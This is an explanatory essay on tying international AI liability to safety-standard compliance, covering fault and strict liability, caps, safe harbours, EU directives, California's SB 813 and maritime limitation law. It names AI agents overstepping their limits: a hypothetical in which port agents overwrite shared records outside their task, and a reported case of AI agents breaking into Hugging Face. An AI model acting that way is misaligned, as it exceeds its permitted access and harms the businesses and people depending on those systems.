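# Linking International AI Liability to Compliance with International Safety Standards

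## What a link between liability and safety standards is

Liability law determines who pays for harm. A safety standard is a written requirement for how a system or its developer must perform. Linking the two makes the amount a developer owes after an accident depend on whether it met the standard. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such a link. An international version would write it into a treaty, since a model released in one country can do damage in many others. Treaties on shipping, oil pollution, aviation and nuclear power already set who pays for cross-border accidents, and some of them make liability depend on how the company behaved. No AI treaty does this yet.

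### One accident under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often draw that line by the amount of computation used in training, which the EU AI Act sets at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Ports in countries B, C and D use software agents built on the model to book freight and clear customs. While working through a backlog, the agents start overwriting records in a database that all three ports share, and cargo stands still for nine days. Importers, hauliers and the ports lose $3 billion: $1.6 billion in B, $1 billion in C and $400 million in D. The developer holds a certificate showing that its model met an international safety standard. Its assets and insurance together would let it pay $2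 billion.

Under fault liability, the developer has to pay only if it fell short of the care the law requires. Victims must usually prove that it fell short and that this caused their loss. Suppose the claimants in B obtain the developer's test logs and show that it never tested the agents on long unattended runs. The claimants in C cannot get the logs, and nobody in D can afford to sue. The developer then owes $1.6 billion. If the claimants in B had also failed, it would owe nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" for victims, because the choices that matter are made inside a few laboratories.

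Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. If a developer with $2 billion causes $3 billion in harm and its liability has no upper limit, it owes the full amount, but the victims receive only about 67 cents on the dollar. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Some forms of strict liability are stricter than others. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that in product liability law a claimant need not show carelessness but must still show that the product was defective. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, for which liability does not normally depend on a defect.

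A liability cap is the most that a liable party has to pay for one event or one victim. Suppose a treaty imposes strict liability on every developer and caps it at $600 million per event for certified developers. The victims now receive 20 percent of their losses, which comes to $320 million in B, $200 million in C and $80 million in D. They bear the other $2.4 billion themselves unless a government or a compensation fund covers it. The certificate reduces the developer's legal liability by $2.4 billion but saves it only $1.4 billion, because the developer could never have paid more than $2 billion.

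A safe harbour protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a complete safe harbour, a developer that meets the conditions owes no damages, even if test logs presented in court show that it was careless. The same developer would have to pay under ordinary fault liability, whether or not it held a certificate.

| Rule | Developer owes | Developer pays | Loss left with victims |
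|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, with fault proved only in B | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | $1.4bn |
| Strict liability, no cap | $3bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| Strict liability, $600m cap for certified developers | $0.6bn | $0.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Complete safe harbour | $0 | $0 | $3bn |

The table assumes that courts in all three countries apply the same rule, but they would have no reason to do so without a treaty. A's parliament can enact a safe harbour for its own courts, but a judge in B may well apply B's law because the damage happened there. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, lists this among the obstacles to compensation for cross-border AI harm, along with doubt about which court has jurisdiction, differing compensation standards and courts of very unequal capacity. A developer that wants its certificate to count in B, C and D would therefore need those countries to agree to recognise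 it.

### The standard, the proof and the legal effect

People who call a developer "compliant" may mean any of three things, and the port case shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

The standard is a text that might, for example, require an agent to stop and ask a person before it changes records outside its assigned task. The proof is the evidence that a particular model or developer meets the standard. One kind of proof is certification, a statement by a body other than the developer. In this case the certifier ran the agents 1,000 times in March and saw them stop in 996 runs. A developer's own declaration is a weaker kind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and other civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties on frontier developers rest on such self-declarations, and asked for the means to verify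 them. The legal effect is what a treaty or statute attaches to the proof, here the $600 million cap. It can range from deciding the case to giving the court one more fact to weigh.

The standard, the certification and the legal protection can each fail separately. The standard may not cover unattended weekend runs. The certifier may have tested the March version of a model that the developer replaced in May. Or the standard and the test may both be sound but modest, and the treaty may give developers who pass far too much protection from liability.

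The treaty's wording also matters, because a developer could meet the standard without holding a certificate, or hold a certificate without meeting the standard. If the treaty protects a developer that *meets the standard*, claimants in B can use the logs after the accident to show that the agents did not meet it. If it protects a developer that *holds a certificate*, the court may have to check only that the certificate was valid on the day of the accident.

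### Three designs

One group of proposals protects firms that comply, though the protection varies widely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give firms that join a private oversight scheme a safe harbour against tort claims (civil claims for harm that do not rest on a contract or a specific statute), but only for harm from users' misuse of the model. The developer in the invented case would gain nothing from it, because nobody misused the port agents. The proposal also considers limiting the safe harbour to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage, or replacing it with a presumption in the firm's favour that would cover all tort claims but that claimants could rebut.

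*Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead starts with strict liability for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. A developer faces only ordinary fault liability if a government agency, or an auditor it has accredited, approves the developer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Even with an approved safety case, the port developer would still owe the claimants in B their $1.6 billion. Both proposals use the term "safe harbour", but a victim can learn very little from the term alone about what she can recover.

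A second design keeps fault liability for certified developers and makes the others strictly liable, perhaps without limit. To a developer deciding whether to seek a certificate, this can look much like the first design, because the developer cares about the difference between what it would owe with a certificate and without one. A treaty can create that difference by lowering liability for certified developers or by raising it for the others. For victims, the starting point matters a good deal. If the treaty starts from uncapped strict liability and caps it for certified developers, the certified port developer pays $600 million however careful or careless it was. If the treaty starts from fault liability and raises it for uncertified developers, the certified port developer pays $1.6 billion or nothing, depending on who gets the logs.

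The third design treats compliance as evidence of due care. The developer shows its certificate, the claimants in B respond with the logs, and the court weighs both. This design requires the least change to national legal systems, many of which already let courts consider industry standards. It also affects the fewest cases. Where liability is strict, the developer must pay whether or not it took care, so proof of care can matter only if the treaty lets a developer lose its liability cap through its own conduct.

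### The law in December 2026

No convention on AI liability appears to be in force or under negotiation. Tran found that the debate was still mainly confined to national regimes and, given the political barriers, did not propose a specific international institution. Villalobos and Maas (2024) observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that proposals for AI treaties have tended to skip questions of design. Any claim about how an AI liability treaty would work is therefore an inference from other fields.

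The nearest existing instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, describes it as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention contains no civil liability scheme. Parties must provide effective remedies when AI violates fundamental rights, but national law determines who pays, what proof is required and the maximum sum. According to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a Korean report from September, the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, while the United States had signed but not ratified it and China had done neither.

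A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 already provided for "further instruments" on specific issues, so a liability protocol is legally conceivable. No party seems to have proposed one.

Other talks are further from such a link. In November 2026 governments extended the UN talks on autonomous weapons by two years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The European Commission is pressing for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The German conservative Axel Voss may have come closer to the link than any other politician. In a European Parliament speech in October, he called for an inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release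 and liability requirements, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Earlier proposals for an international AI organisation include one that would certify states rather than firms.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to harmonise part of AI liability among EU members. The draft kept fault liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed that a breach of certain safety duties caused the system's harmful output. This was a mild form of the second design, since breaking the rules would have weakened the developer's position in court. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers, as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported,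 and said it would assess whether to table another. In December 2025 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted down a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court.

The argument returned in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability act, and the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the directive's failure and pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objects that fines under the Act punish a company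 without compensating anybody. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that some of the recent incidents happened during testing, which has intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm that a system causes before its commercial release. A developer that obtains its certificate just before release would not have one during testing, so a link that relied on that certificate would either miss such accidents or treat every developer involved as uncertified.

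The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and makes their producers strictly liable for defects. Only natural persons can claim under it, so if B, C and D were EU members, the ports and hauliers still could not use it to recover their business losses. They would have to rely on contracts and on national fault rules, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as the fallback now that the AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn.

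AI standards are plentiful, unlike treaties. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write them through a joint committee. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support the AI Act, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary risk management framework. For frontier models in Europe, the main text is a code of practice that independent experts drafted under the Commission's AI Office. Much of this material concerns how a company organises itself. For example, a certificate under the ISO/IEC standard on AI management shows that the developer has procedures for handling risk, but it provides no evidence that port agents will leave a database alone.

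### The main hope and the main fear

The link is intended to create a common minimum level of safety across countries. Scholefield and colleagues prefer international agreements to domestic rules partly because states that compete over AI may neglect safety. If the cap applied in every country that joined the treaty, a developer would have the same reason to meet the standard wherever it was based, and a government would gain less from setting weaker rules than its neighbours. The link might also correct a weakness of relying on liability alone. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their findings may be used against them. A certificate that required the investigation and reduced the developer's liability in return would counter this effect, provided the certifier demanded real tests.

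Developers could earn protection by meeting a poor standard. If the standard doesn't cover long unattended runs, the port developer can meet every requirement, cause the accident and still keep its cap. It also has little financial reason to test for anything the standard leaves out. Better drafting may not be enough, because the tests may be too weak to support a certificate. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote that evaluations could not yet certify with confidence that a system is safe. If the developer held a certificate based on such tests, the cap would leave the victims in B, C and D to bear $2.4 billion of a $3 billion loss.

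## How much weight compliance carries in court

When the port developer produces its compliance certificate in court, the judge needs a rule for how much weight to give it. Five rules are described here, ranging from letting the certificate end the case to ignoring it. They differ in who has to prove what, and in what a claimant with good evidence can still win.

### Five grades

If compliance gives immunity, a developer that proves it held a valid certificate for the model defeats the claim, regardless of what the claimants can show about its conduct. The claimants can dispute only whether the conditions for immunity were met, for example by proving that the certificate had lapsed or, if the law makes an exception for intentional harm, that the harm was intentional. Illinois's SB 3444 is one recent attempt to give frontier developers this kind of immunity.

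If certification is conclusive proof of care, the court must treat the certified developer as careful. Claims based on carelessness then fail, but claimants can still sue on grounds that do not depend on care, such as breach of contract or strict liability for a defective product. Lawmakers can also make compliance conclusive proof that a product is not defective. From 1996, Michigan law treated a medicine as free of defects if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it and the company had kept to the approval. The rule did not apply if claimants showed that the company had misled the agency. The state legislature repealed it in 2023.

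Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took care until the claimants show otherwise. How much they must show depends on the presumption's strength. A weak presumption disappears once they introduce evidence that could support the opposite finding, while a strong one stays in place until they persuade the court. Texas's general product liability statute creates a strong one. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard, the claimant must prove that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information. Under that rule, the claimants in B could not win just by showing that the developer never tested its agents on long unattended runs. They would have to prove that the standard should have required such tests.

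A certificate of compliance can be one piece of evidence, which the judge or jury considers alongside the test logs and expert testimony without having to give it any particular weight. Compliance can also be irrelevant, either because a statute bars it as evidence or because the defendant is liable however careful it was.

The value of a certificate also depends on who has to prove fault. Victims usually do, but some countries reverse the burden for certain defendants. Since its fowl pest decision of 1968, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required the manufacturer of a defective product to prove that it was not at fault. The table below shows what claimants recover from a certified port developer under fault liability. It assumes that the court in B finds the logs persuasive and that C reverses the burden as Germany does.

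| Grade | What the court asks | B ($1.6bn loss, has the logs) | C ($1bn loss, no logs, developer must prove care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Was the certificate valid? | $0 | $0 |
| Conclusive proof of care | Was the certificate valid? | $0, unless another ground of claim exists | $0, unless another ground of claim exists |
| Rebuttable presumption | Have the claimants disproved care? | $1.6bn | $0 |
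| One piece of evidence | What does all the evidence show? | $1.6bn | $1bn or $0, depending on the developer's other evidence |
| No relevance | What does the other evidence show? | $1.6bn | $1bn, unless the developer proves care another way |

If C followed the usual rule that claimants must prove fault, they would recover nothing in any row, because they have no logs. A presumption therefore costs the claimants a billion dollars under C's current rule but nothing under the usual one.

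### What failing the standard proves

American product liability law gives more weight to a violation of a safety rule than to compliance with one. Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court may consider that in deciding whether it is defective, but a jury can still find a defect. The usual explanation is that government safety rules set a minimum, and a careful manufacturer may have to do more.

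If a regulation required agents to stop and ask a person before changing records outside their task, and the port agents did not stop, their design would be defective as to that risk. The claimants would still have to prove that the defect caused their losses. If the agents had complied, the claimants could still argue that a safer design was available and that the developer should have used it.

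Section 4 covers statutes and administrative regulations, not voluntary standards from bodies such as ISO. US courts ordinarily treat compliance or noncompliance with a voluntary standard as evidence. An international AI safety standard would therefore have the stronger effect against developers only after a legislature or agency made it binding.

Treaty drafters could combine the legal effects of compliance and non-compliance in any way. They might treat compliance only as evidence of care but non-compliance as proof of fault, which favours victims. Or they could give certified developers a presumption of care and attach no consequence to the lack of a certificate, which favours developers.

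### When a regulator's approval ends the claim

Approval by a federal agency sometimes protects a US defendant much more than section 4 suggests. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's heart disease. The FDA had approved the device after its most demanding review, which the Supreme Court noted took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. The federal statute on medical devices barred states from imposing safety "requirements" different from the federal ones. The court held that a state's ordinary law of negligence and strict liability imposes requirements too, so the Riegels' claims failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, because such a claim adds no requirements to the federal ones.

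A year later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned about the method but did not prohibit it. The Court upheld the verdict against Wyeth because Congress had written no clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen its warning without waiting for permission.

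The same agency had approved both products. The outcomes differed because the statutes were worded differently and because a drug company could improve its label on its own. A frontier developer can usually add a safeguard to its model or restrict what its agents may do whenever it likes, so its position is more like Wyeth's. It would be closer to Medtronic's if a treaty prohibited changing a certified model without the certifier's consent.

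*Riegel* also matters for AI bills, because a clause that overrides state "requirements" may remove claims for damages without mentioning liability.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) also treats compliance and non-compliance unequally. Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including "relevant product safety requirements", foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Compliance is therefore one factor in the developer's favour.

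Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. It also presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. If the complexity of the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that she shows is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. They would not help the ports and hauliers, because businesses cannot claim, but they would help a patient in C who fell ill because her medicine was stuck in the port. The developer could not defeat her claim by withholding logs that a court had ordered it to produce.

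Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the defect was due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. This is narrower than a general compliance defence, because the law must have required the dangerous feature itself. If a customs law obliged the agents to overwrite conflicting records, and the overwriting caused the harm, the developer could rely on Article 11. The exemption would not protect a developer that met every requirement but shipped an agent prone to deleting data.

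Under article 40 of the EU AI Act, an AI system or general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption spares a developer from having to demonstrate compliance to regulators in some other way, but it does not extend to whether the product was defective or the developer careless, which is the question in a damages claim. Recital 9 adds that the Act does not affect people's rights to compensation under other EU law. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, a developer can hardly argue under article 11 of the Product Liability Directive that the law forced it to build the product that way.

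In court, the AI Act and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive together mostly favour the claimant. If she proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement in the AI Act that was meant to prevent her kind of injury, she can ask the court to presume that the product was defective. If the developer proves that it conformed to a harmonised standard, the judge considers this as one circumstance among others under article 7 of the directive.

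### How SB 813 lost its defence

California's SB 813 is the best record of legislators debating how much weight compliance should carry in AI cases. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 on behalf of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Over the next sixteen months, the bill went from offering near immunity for compliance to a rebuttable presumption, then to no rule on liability, and then to treating compliance as one piece of evidence.

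In the March 2025 draft, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage would have an affirmative defence (one it must raise and prove) if such a body had certified the model at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It would not have covered all the losses in the port case, because cargo delays mostly cause lost business rather than injury or property damage.

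The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the hearing on 29 April, objected that the draft bill gave nearly total immunity to everyone, including companies that merely used a certified product. In the committee's example, a fleet operator notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the operator nor the developer. The certifier could at most lose its designation. A coalition of civil society groups added that the immunity would continue even while the attorney general was removing that designation. The committee also expected certified companies to stop looking for new risks, and competing certifiers to lower their standards.

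Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman defended the exchange in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). He argued that a certified company would have to meet a heightened standard of care, resulting in "a system of less risk than the industry standard". Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill stressed legal clarity.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, had the best answer to both points. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed sound industry practice. A company that meets meaningful certification standards can therefore argue that it took due care, and it needs no special defence. If the standards are poor, injured people should not lose their claims because a company met them. The defence therefore makes the most difference to a company whose certificate would not persuade a judge that it took due care. A developer might still reply that juries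 are unpredictable and that it is paying for certainty, but the committee was not prepared to provide that certainty if it meant injured people could lose their claims.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. This covered only developers, so companies using certified products lost their protection, and claimants could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". That wording resembles the weak kind of presumption described in section 604 of California's Evidence Code. Claimants in ordinary California negligence cases must already prove carelessness, so a presumption that gives way to contrary evidence adds little, and the claimants in B could have answered it with the logs. The change was therefore larger than it may sound. The committee approved the amended bill by ten votes to none.

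The presumption disappeared next, for less clear reasons. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that it might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, and could make trials more complex. This is an odd prediction for a rule that favours defendants. The committee put the cost of a court day at about $10,500 in staff time and held the bill back in May 2025. In October Freedman told Axios that a refined bill would change the type of legal protection after input from a variety of groups, but he gave no further reason. The version of 5 January 2026 created a state commission on AI standards instead. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability rule among the new version's provisions, although its fiscal note still repeats the estimate of the presumption's cost to the courts. Nobody involved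 seems to have explained the change publicly, but perhaps the drafters decided that a weak presumption was not worth the opposition it attracted.

A new clause brought compliance back into California's SB 813 as evidence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a 1 July hearing, McNerney accepted the clause among several amendments that responded to stakeholders. Amendments in August removed the commission and the plan for the state to develop its own standards. *CA SB813*, on the legislative tracker LegiScan, records final votes on 30 August of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

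### What SB 813 does now

Under section 8898.4(b) of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from an AI system. This is the fourth grade of weight. The clause may have little practical effect, since a California court could probably have admitted such an audit without it. A developer gains mainly by avoiding an argument over whether the jury may hear about the audit.

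Several details weaken the clause further or make its effect hard to predict. The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. A developer that ignored a bad report could therefore still point to the audit, and the claimants would want to read the report. The July draft required an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words, so a developer might offer an audit of its company procedures. The clause does not specify who must carry out the audit. The July draft also referred to standards the state had *published*, while the enacted version refers to those *identified* under the law.

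The last change worried the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In its letter of 25 August, BSA (2026) complained that the bill had no clear process for identifying a standard and no test for courts to decide whether a standard applied to the system and the harm at issue. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy voluntary audits to have something to show a jury. It asked for a rule that neither the absence of an audit nor a failure to follow an identified standard could by itself establish negligence.

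Under section 8898.4(a) of SB 813 as enacted, the law does not create liability solely for failure to comply with a standard, and no company has to undergo an audit as a condition of doing business. But neither provision stops a claimant from arguing, under ordinary negligence law, that a careful developer would have commissioned an audit. Compliance and non-compliance may therefore both end up as evidence, because the statute makes compliance relevant and nothing excludes evidence of non-compliance.

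The rest of the law concerns the auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them, including expertise and independence from the companies they assess. They may charge those companies market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance over misrepresentations in audit reports. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Courts may therefore wait about a year before the state has identified any standard to which the clause can apply.

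### Other AI laws and bills

Two state laws often appear in lists of AI safe harbours, though neither protects a developer from lawsuits by the people it harms. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Courts would presume that a developer had used such care if it complied with the Act and the attorney general's rules. The presumption applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general, and the Act gave private individuals no right to sue. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

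The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, likewise leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It gives a defence to a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest generative AI profile of the risk management framework issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with another recognised framework. Discovery through testing or outside feedback also counts, but compliance alone is not enough. The defence concerns penalties owed to the state. If the port developer did business in Texas, the defence would not affect an importer's claim for damages.

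Other states have given compliance different weight. The Ohio Legislature's analysis of HB 628 describes a rebuttable presumption *against liability* in suits over injury or property damage from a verified AI system. This is wider than California's abandoned presumption of *care*, because it could also help a developer under strict liability, where the developer's care is irrelevant. At the other extreme, Connecticut's verification pilot excludes evidence of verification from enforcement actions by the attorney general and state agencies. CBIA, the state's main business association, describes this exclusion in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* and complains that the scheme is not a true safe harbour. A later bill replaced the pilot's provisions with substantially similar ones, under which the state may approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General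 Assembly's (2026) bill analysis.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, and a federal centre would refer problems to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection outlines the draft in some detail and mentions no rule on damages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own legislative framework the same month. Under the framework, evaluators would publish a critical review of a developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with it. Such a review is not a certificate, so a court would have no passing result on which to base a presumption, though either side might quote from the review at trial.

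### Which grade could courts in many countries apply alike?

Immunity and conclusive proof of care are the easiest to apply consistently. A judge in B, C or D only has to check a register to see whether the certificate is valid, so differences in procedure hardly matter. But every country would have to accept the mistakes of a certifier that it may not control, and to turn away its own citizens even when they had the logs as evidence. Some courts would probably find that this conflicts with a constitutional right to a remedy, and parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention would also have to reconcile it with the remedies that the convention requires.

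Governments could agree far more easily to treat the compliance certificate as evidence, because this option changes national law least. For the same reason, the treaty would achieve very little uniformity. A jury in one country might find the certificate persuasive, while a judge in another might barely consider it.

A rebuttable presumption depends on national law more than any other grade. Its effect varies with access to documents and, as the claimants in C show, with who had the burden of proof to begin with. An American claimant can usually demand a company's internal records before trial, while claimants in many other countries cannot, so the same presumption would be easy to rebut in one place and almost impossible in another. The standard of proof varies too. English judges decide what is more likely than not, while German judges must ordinarily be convinced. For a presumption to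 work the same way everywhere, the treaty would need its own rules on what triggers it, how strong it is, what rebuts it and which documents the developer must hand over. Such rules can at least be drafted. A 2009 aviation convention spells out a presumption tied to security rules, and article 10 of the Product Liability Directive contains much of the rest, though the Directive covers countries that already share a legislature and a court.

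Shipping law offers a more modest model. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, a treaty on the carriage of goods by sea, a bill of lading is proof that the carrier received the goods as described, unless the carrier shows otherwise. Once the bill has passed to a third party acting in good faith, the carrier can no longer dispute the description. Courts in many countries can apply this rule consistently because the bill records a simple fact, such as how many crates were loaded.

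A treaty on AI could give a certificate similar force for the facts it records and leave the question of care open. Unless somebody proved fraud, every court would have to accept that the certifier ran the port agents 1,000 times in March and that they stopped in 996 runs. The developer would not have to prove this again in each country, but the claimants in B could still win by showing that the developer never tested the agents on a long unattended run. Developers who want the certificate to protect them on the question of care would find this inadequate. They would need at least a strong presumption that they had taken care, and governments would then have to agree on much of the law of evidence as well as on AI safety.

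## Caps that are lost through fault or non-compliance: shipping, oil and hazardous waste

If a treaty caps what certified developers owe, it must also define the conduct that loses a developer that cap. Maritime law has dealt with this question longest. Careless shipowners used to lose the cap, but now only reckless ones do. Two other treaties, on oil pollution and hazardous waste, made financial protection depend directly on compliance with safety rules.

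### How a shipowner's cap works

After a collision or a fire, the shipowner asks a court to declare that its liability is limited. The barrister White explains in *Breaking the Limit* that the cap under the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims depends on the ship's tonnage. The owner or its insurer guarantees that sum, and the claimants divide it in proportion to their losses. The cap applies even if the captain was grossly careless, because only the company's own conduct can break it.

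A liability cap can be far lower than the damages awarded. In July 2012 a chemical cargo exploded on the container ship MSC Flaminia in the mid-Atlantic, and three crew members died. Arbitrators awarded the ship's owner about $200 million against MSC, the company that had chartered it. MSC asked the English Admiralty Court to limit its liability to about £28.2 million. In April 2022, in *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company S.A. v Stolt Tank Containers B.V*, Judge Baker rejected the owner's attempt to break the cap because the arbitrators had found that MSC was not even negligent, and the owner had no arguable case that MSC knew an accident would probably follow. The two companies went on to argue about which losses the cap covered.

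### From carelessness to recklessness

The 1969 Civil Liability Convention made tanker owners strictly liable for oil pollution up to a cap. An owner lost the cap if the spill resulted from its "actual fault or privity". Privity means knowing about somebody else's fault and going along with it. Ordinary carelessness by the owner was enough to lose the cap, but carelessness by the crew alone was not.

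English courts applied the same phrase, which also appeared in older shipping laws, to bad management. In 1977 the tanker Marion dropped its anchor on an oil pipeline off north-east England. The master was using an outdated chart that did not show the pipeline. The claim was about $25 million, and the cap was just under £1 million. In 1984 the House of Lords held that the company managing the ship had no proper system for keeping its charts up to date, and treated this as the owner's own fault. English law required the owner to prove it was not at fault, and it could not.

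Article 4 of the 1976 convention made the cap much harder to break. The owner loses it only if the loss resulted from the owner's "personal act or omission" and the owner intended such loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such loss would probably result. In 1992 governments wrote the same test into article V of the oil convention. A careless owner that never considered the danger now keeps its cap. The usual explanation is that shipowners accepted higher limits and, in return, they and their insurers got limits that claimants could hardly ever break.

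The claimant has to prove all of this, a burden English courts call "very heavy". In a 2026 case, counsel could find only one English case in which a claimant had broken the 1976 cap, and only two others in which an attempt to break it had survived an early application to dismiss it. This is according to the case's entry in the judgments database kept by CMI, the international association of maritime lawyers.

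The only claimant to break the cap in England, the insurer Axa, had to prove that a ship had been sunk deliberately. The Atlantik Confidence, a cargo ship, caught fire in the Gulf of Aden in March 2013 and sank four days later. Axa had insured part of the cargo and claimed about €10.2 million, but the cap was about £7.3 million, to be shared with other claimants. After 29 days of hearings, Teare (2016), in *Kairos Shipping Ltd & Anor v Enka & Co LLC & Ors*, concluded that the chief engineer had started the fire and flooded the ship with the master's agreement, at the request of the owning company's sole shareholder. Nobody had inspected the wreck, which lay in deep water, so the judge relied on circumstantial evidence. The company's office had ordered a change of route into deep water, and the master held an unscheduled abandon-ship drill the next day. The shareholder's companies were in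 financial trouble, and he had lied about where $22 million of insurance money went. The Court of Appeal refused the owner permission to appeal, as the law firm HFW's *Atlantik Confidence* (2017) reported.

The Solong case shows how early a weaker claim can fail. In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the English coast with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. One of the Solong's crew died, and a UK court convicted the captain of manslaughter. The tanker's owner and charterer argued that the Solong was unseaworthy and that its managers probably knew about the captain's dangerous habits. In May 2026 the Admiralty Court found that they had no realistic prospect of proving this. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* reports that the judge also rejected their argument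 that documents disclosed later in the case might supply the evidence. All the claimants will share about $20 million.

That last ruling would matter a great deal for AI, because proof that a developer knew of a danger would mostly be in its internal messages and test logs. If a court can uphold the cap before claimants see those documents, the recklessness exception will rarely help claimants who don't already have evidence from a leak or a public investigation.

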